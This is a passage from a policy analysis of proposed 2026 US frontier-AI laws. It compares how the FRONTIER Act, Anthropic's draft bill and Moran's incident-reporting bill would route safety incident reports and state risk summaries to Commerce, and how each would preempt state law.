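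This would reverse the direction of sharing. California would no longer have to decide whether to send a summary to Washington, because Washington would have it first. The state would instead depend on Commerce to send copies to its Attorney General, although California's AI specialist works at Cal OES. A state that opted in would need its own rule for getting the document to someone with the expertise to understand it.

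Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal government would collect more information than the states do. The bill counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, along with any unauthorized access to a model's weights. It also directs the Under Secretary to create a secure process for handling sensitive information from outside verifiers, the licensed organizations that would assess the largest developers.

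PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) reports that the bill would exempt from FOIA "assessment reports" and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary. But the bill defines an assessment as a review by an outside verifier. If the exemption uses that definition, it may not cover a developer's own report on internal use, which is the document most like a state summary, and Commerce would have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it. Congress should expressly include developers' own reports in the exemption.

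The bill's most contested feature is its effect on state law. Trahan's office says section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The word "new" could mean that existing duties survive, but section 9 seems intended to do more than freeze existing laws, since it is aimed at them. Trahan's office said the three laws would be "federalized" under the June draft. Tech Times noted that critics could not tell how that differed from eliminating them.

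According to CSIS, the White House has wanted Congress to override state AI laws since at least March 2026. CSIS argues that states should keep experimenting because their laws can inform a federal one. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that labor unions, consumer advocates, and industry groups opposed the June draft. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said a combined package could reach a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

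Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, which Politico published on October 16. Developers would report critical safety incidents to Commerce, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Commerce would need a federal judge's order to stop a model. The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosures, audits and incident reporting. On that description, the internal-use summaries might survive because they are not public disclosures, but the states could lose the incident reports they are clearly allowed to share.

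CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release, and could forestall stronger regulation. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* noted that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic AI risk.

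Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a smaller proposal, is the most promising for speed. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The risks it covers include chemical and nuclear ones. If Commerce had designated the model as covered, the April 12 finding would be due by April 19, more than three months before the state summary. Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, support the bill.

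| Federal proposal | What Commerce would receive | Copies for states | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | Incident reports | Yes, from the developer | Three-year bar on state laws about how developers build models |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports and reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | For attorneys general who opt in | Bars new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
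| Anthropic's draft | Incident reports and evaluators' findings of imminent risk | None mentioned in Business Today's or CNA's account | Overrides rules on public risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
| Moran's bill | Reports of incidents and dangerous capabilities | None mentioned in Gladewater Mirror's account | Not mentioned in that account |

Congress would write a better law if it knew what the state filings contain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, including federal policy. Its summary calls for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents but does not discuss passing individual filings between governments. Confidential summaries that nobody outside Cal OES reads will provide little evidence. The state could publish a yearly anonymized account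 of these summaries, as it must for incidents. Congress would then learn how often developers find serious dangers and how much detail they report, though the account would not help a chemist assess a particular model.

### Comparing the options

The dates below use the April 12 finding and assume, as before, that a state takes 14 days to read a summary.

| Option | Leak risk | When federal specialists could see it | Legal certainty | Trust needed between governments |
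|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add summaries to the sharing clause | Highest if the state forwards everything | August 13 | High for future filings | Considerable, since the recipient promises nothing |
| Require written terms | Lower, especially with on-site viewing | August 13 if the terms are ready | High if the statute allows sharing | Moderate, because the state can hardly enforce them |
| Share only in an emergency | Lowest | July 30 at the earliest, possibly never | Low, because lawyers can dispute the trigger | Little |
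| Standing agreement alone | Low | August 13 if the state may share | High in New York, doubtful in California and Illinois | Most |
| Developer files with both | An extra copy of every summary | July 30 | High with consent or a federal law, doubtful if a state compels it | Little |
| Federal collection | One large federal store of secrets | April 19 under Moran's bill; unclear under the FRONTIER Act | Highest, if the law protects the right documents | States must trust Commerce to send copies |

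A state acting alone would do best to combine the amended sharing clause with written terms that limit use, and to negotiate a standing agreement before it needs one. The amendment gives the state legal power to share, and the terms answer the fair objection that this power is too broad. To get the summary sooner, the state would also need a shorter deadline for serious findings, such as Delaney and colleagues' 14 days or Moran's seven.

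The FRONTIER Act could affect these reforms differently. Section 9 would probably bar a state from adding a new deadline, because a deadline is an obligation on developers. A sharing clause imposes no obligation on developers and governs only what state officials may do with documents they already hold. If California amended its clause now, the change would therefore have a good chance of surviving, provided that the duty to file the summaries also survived.
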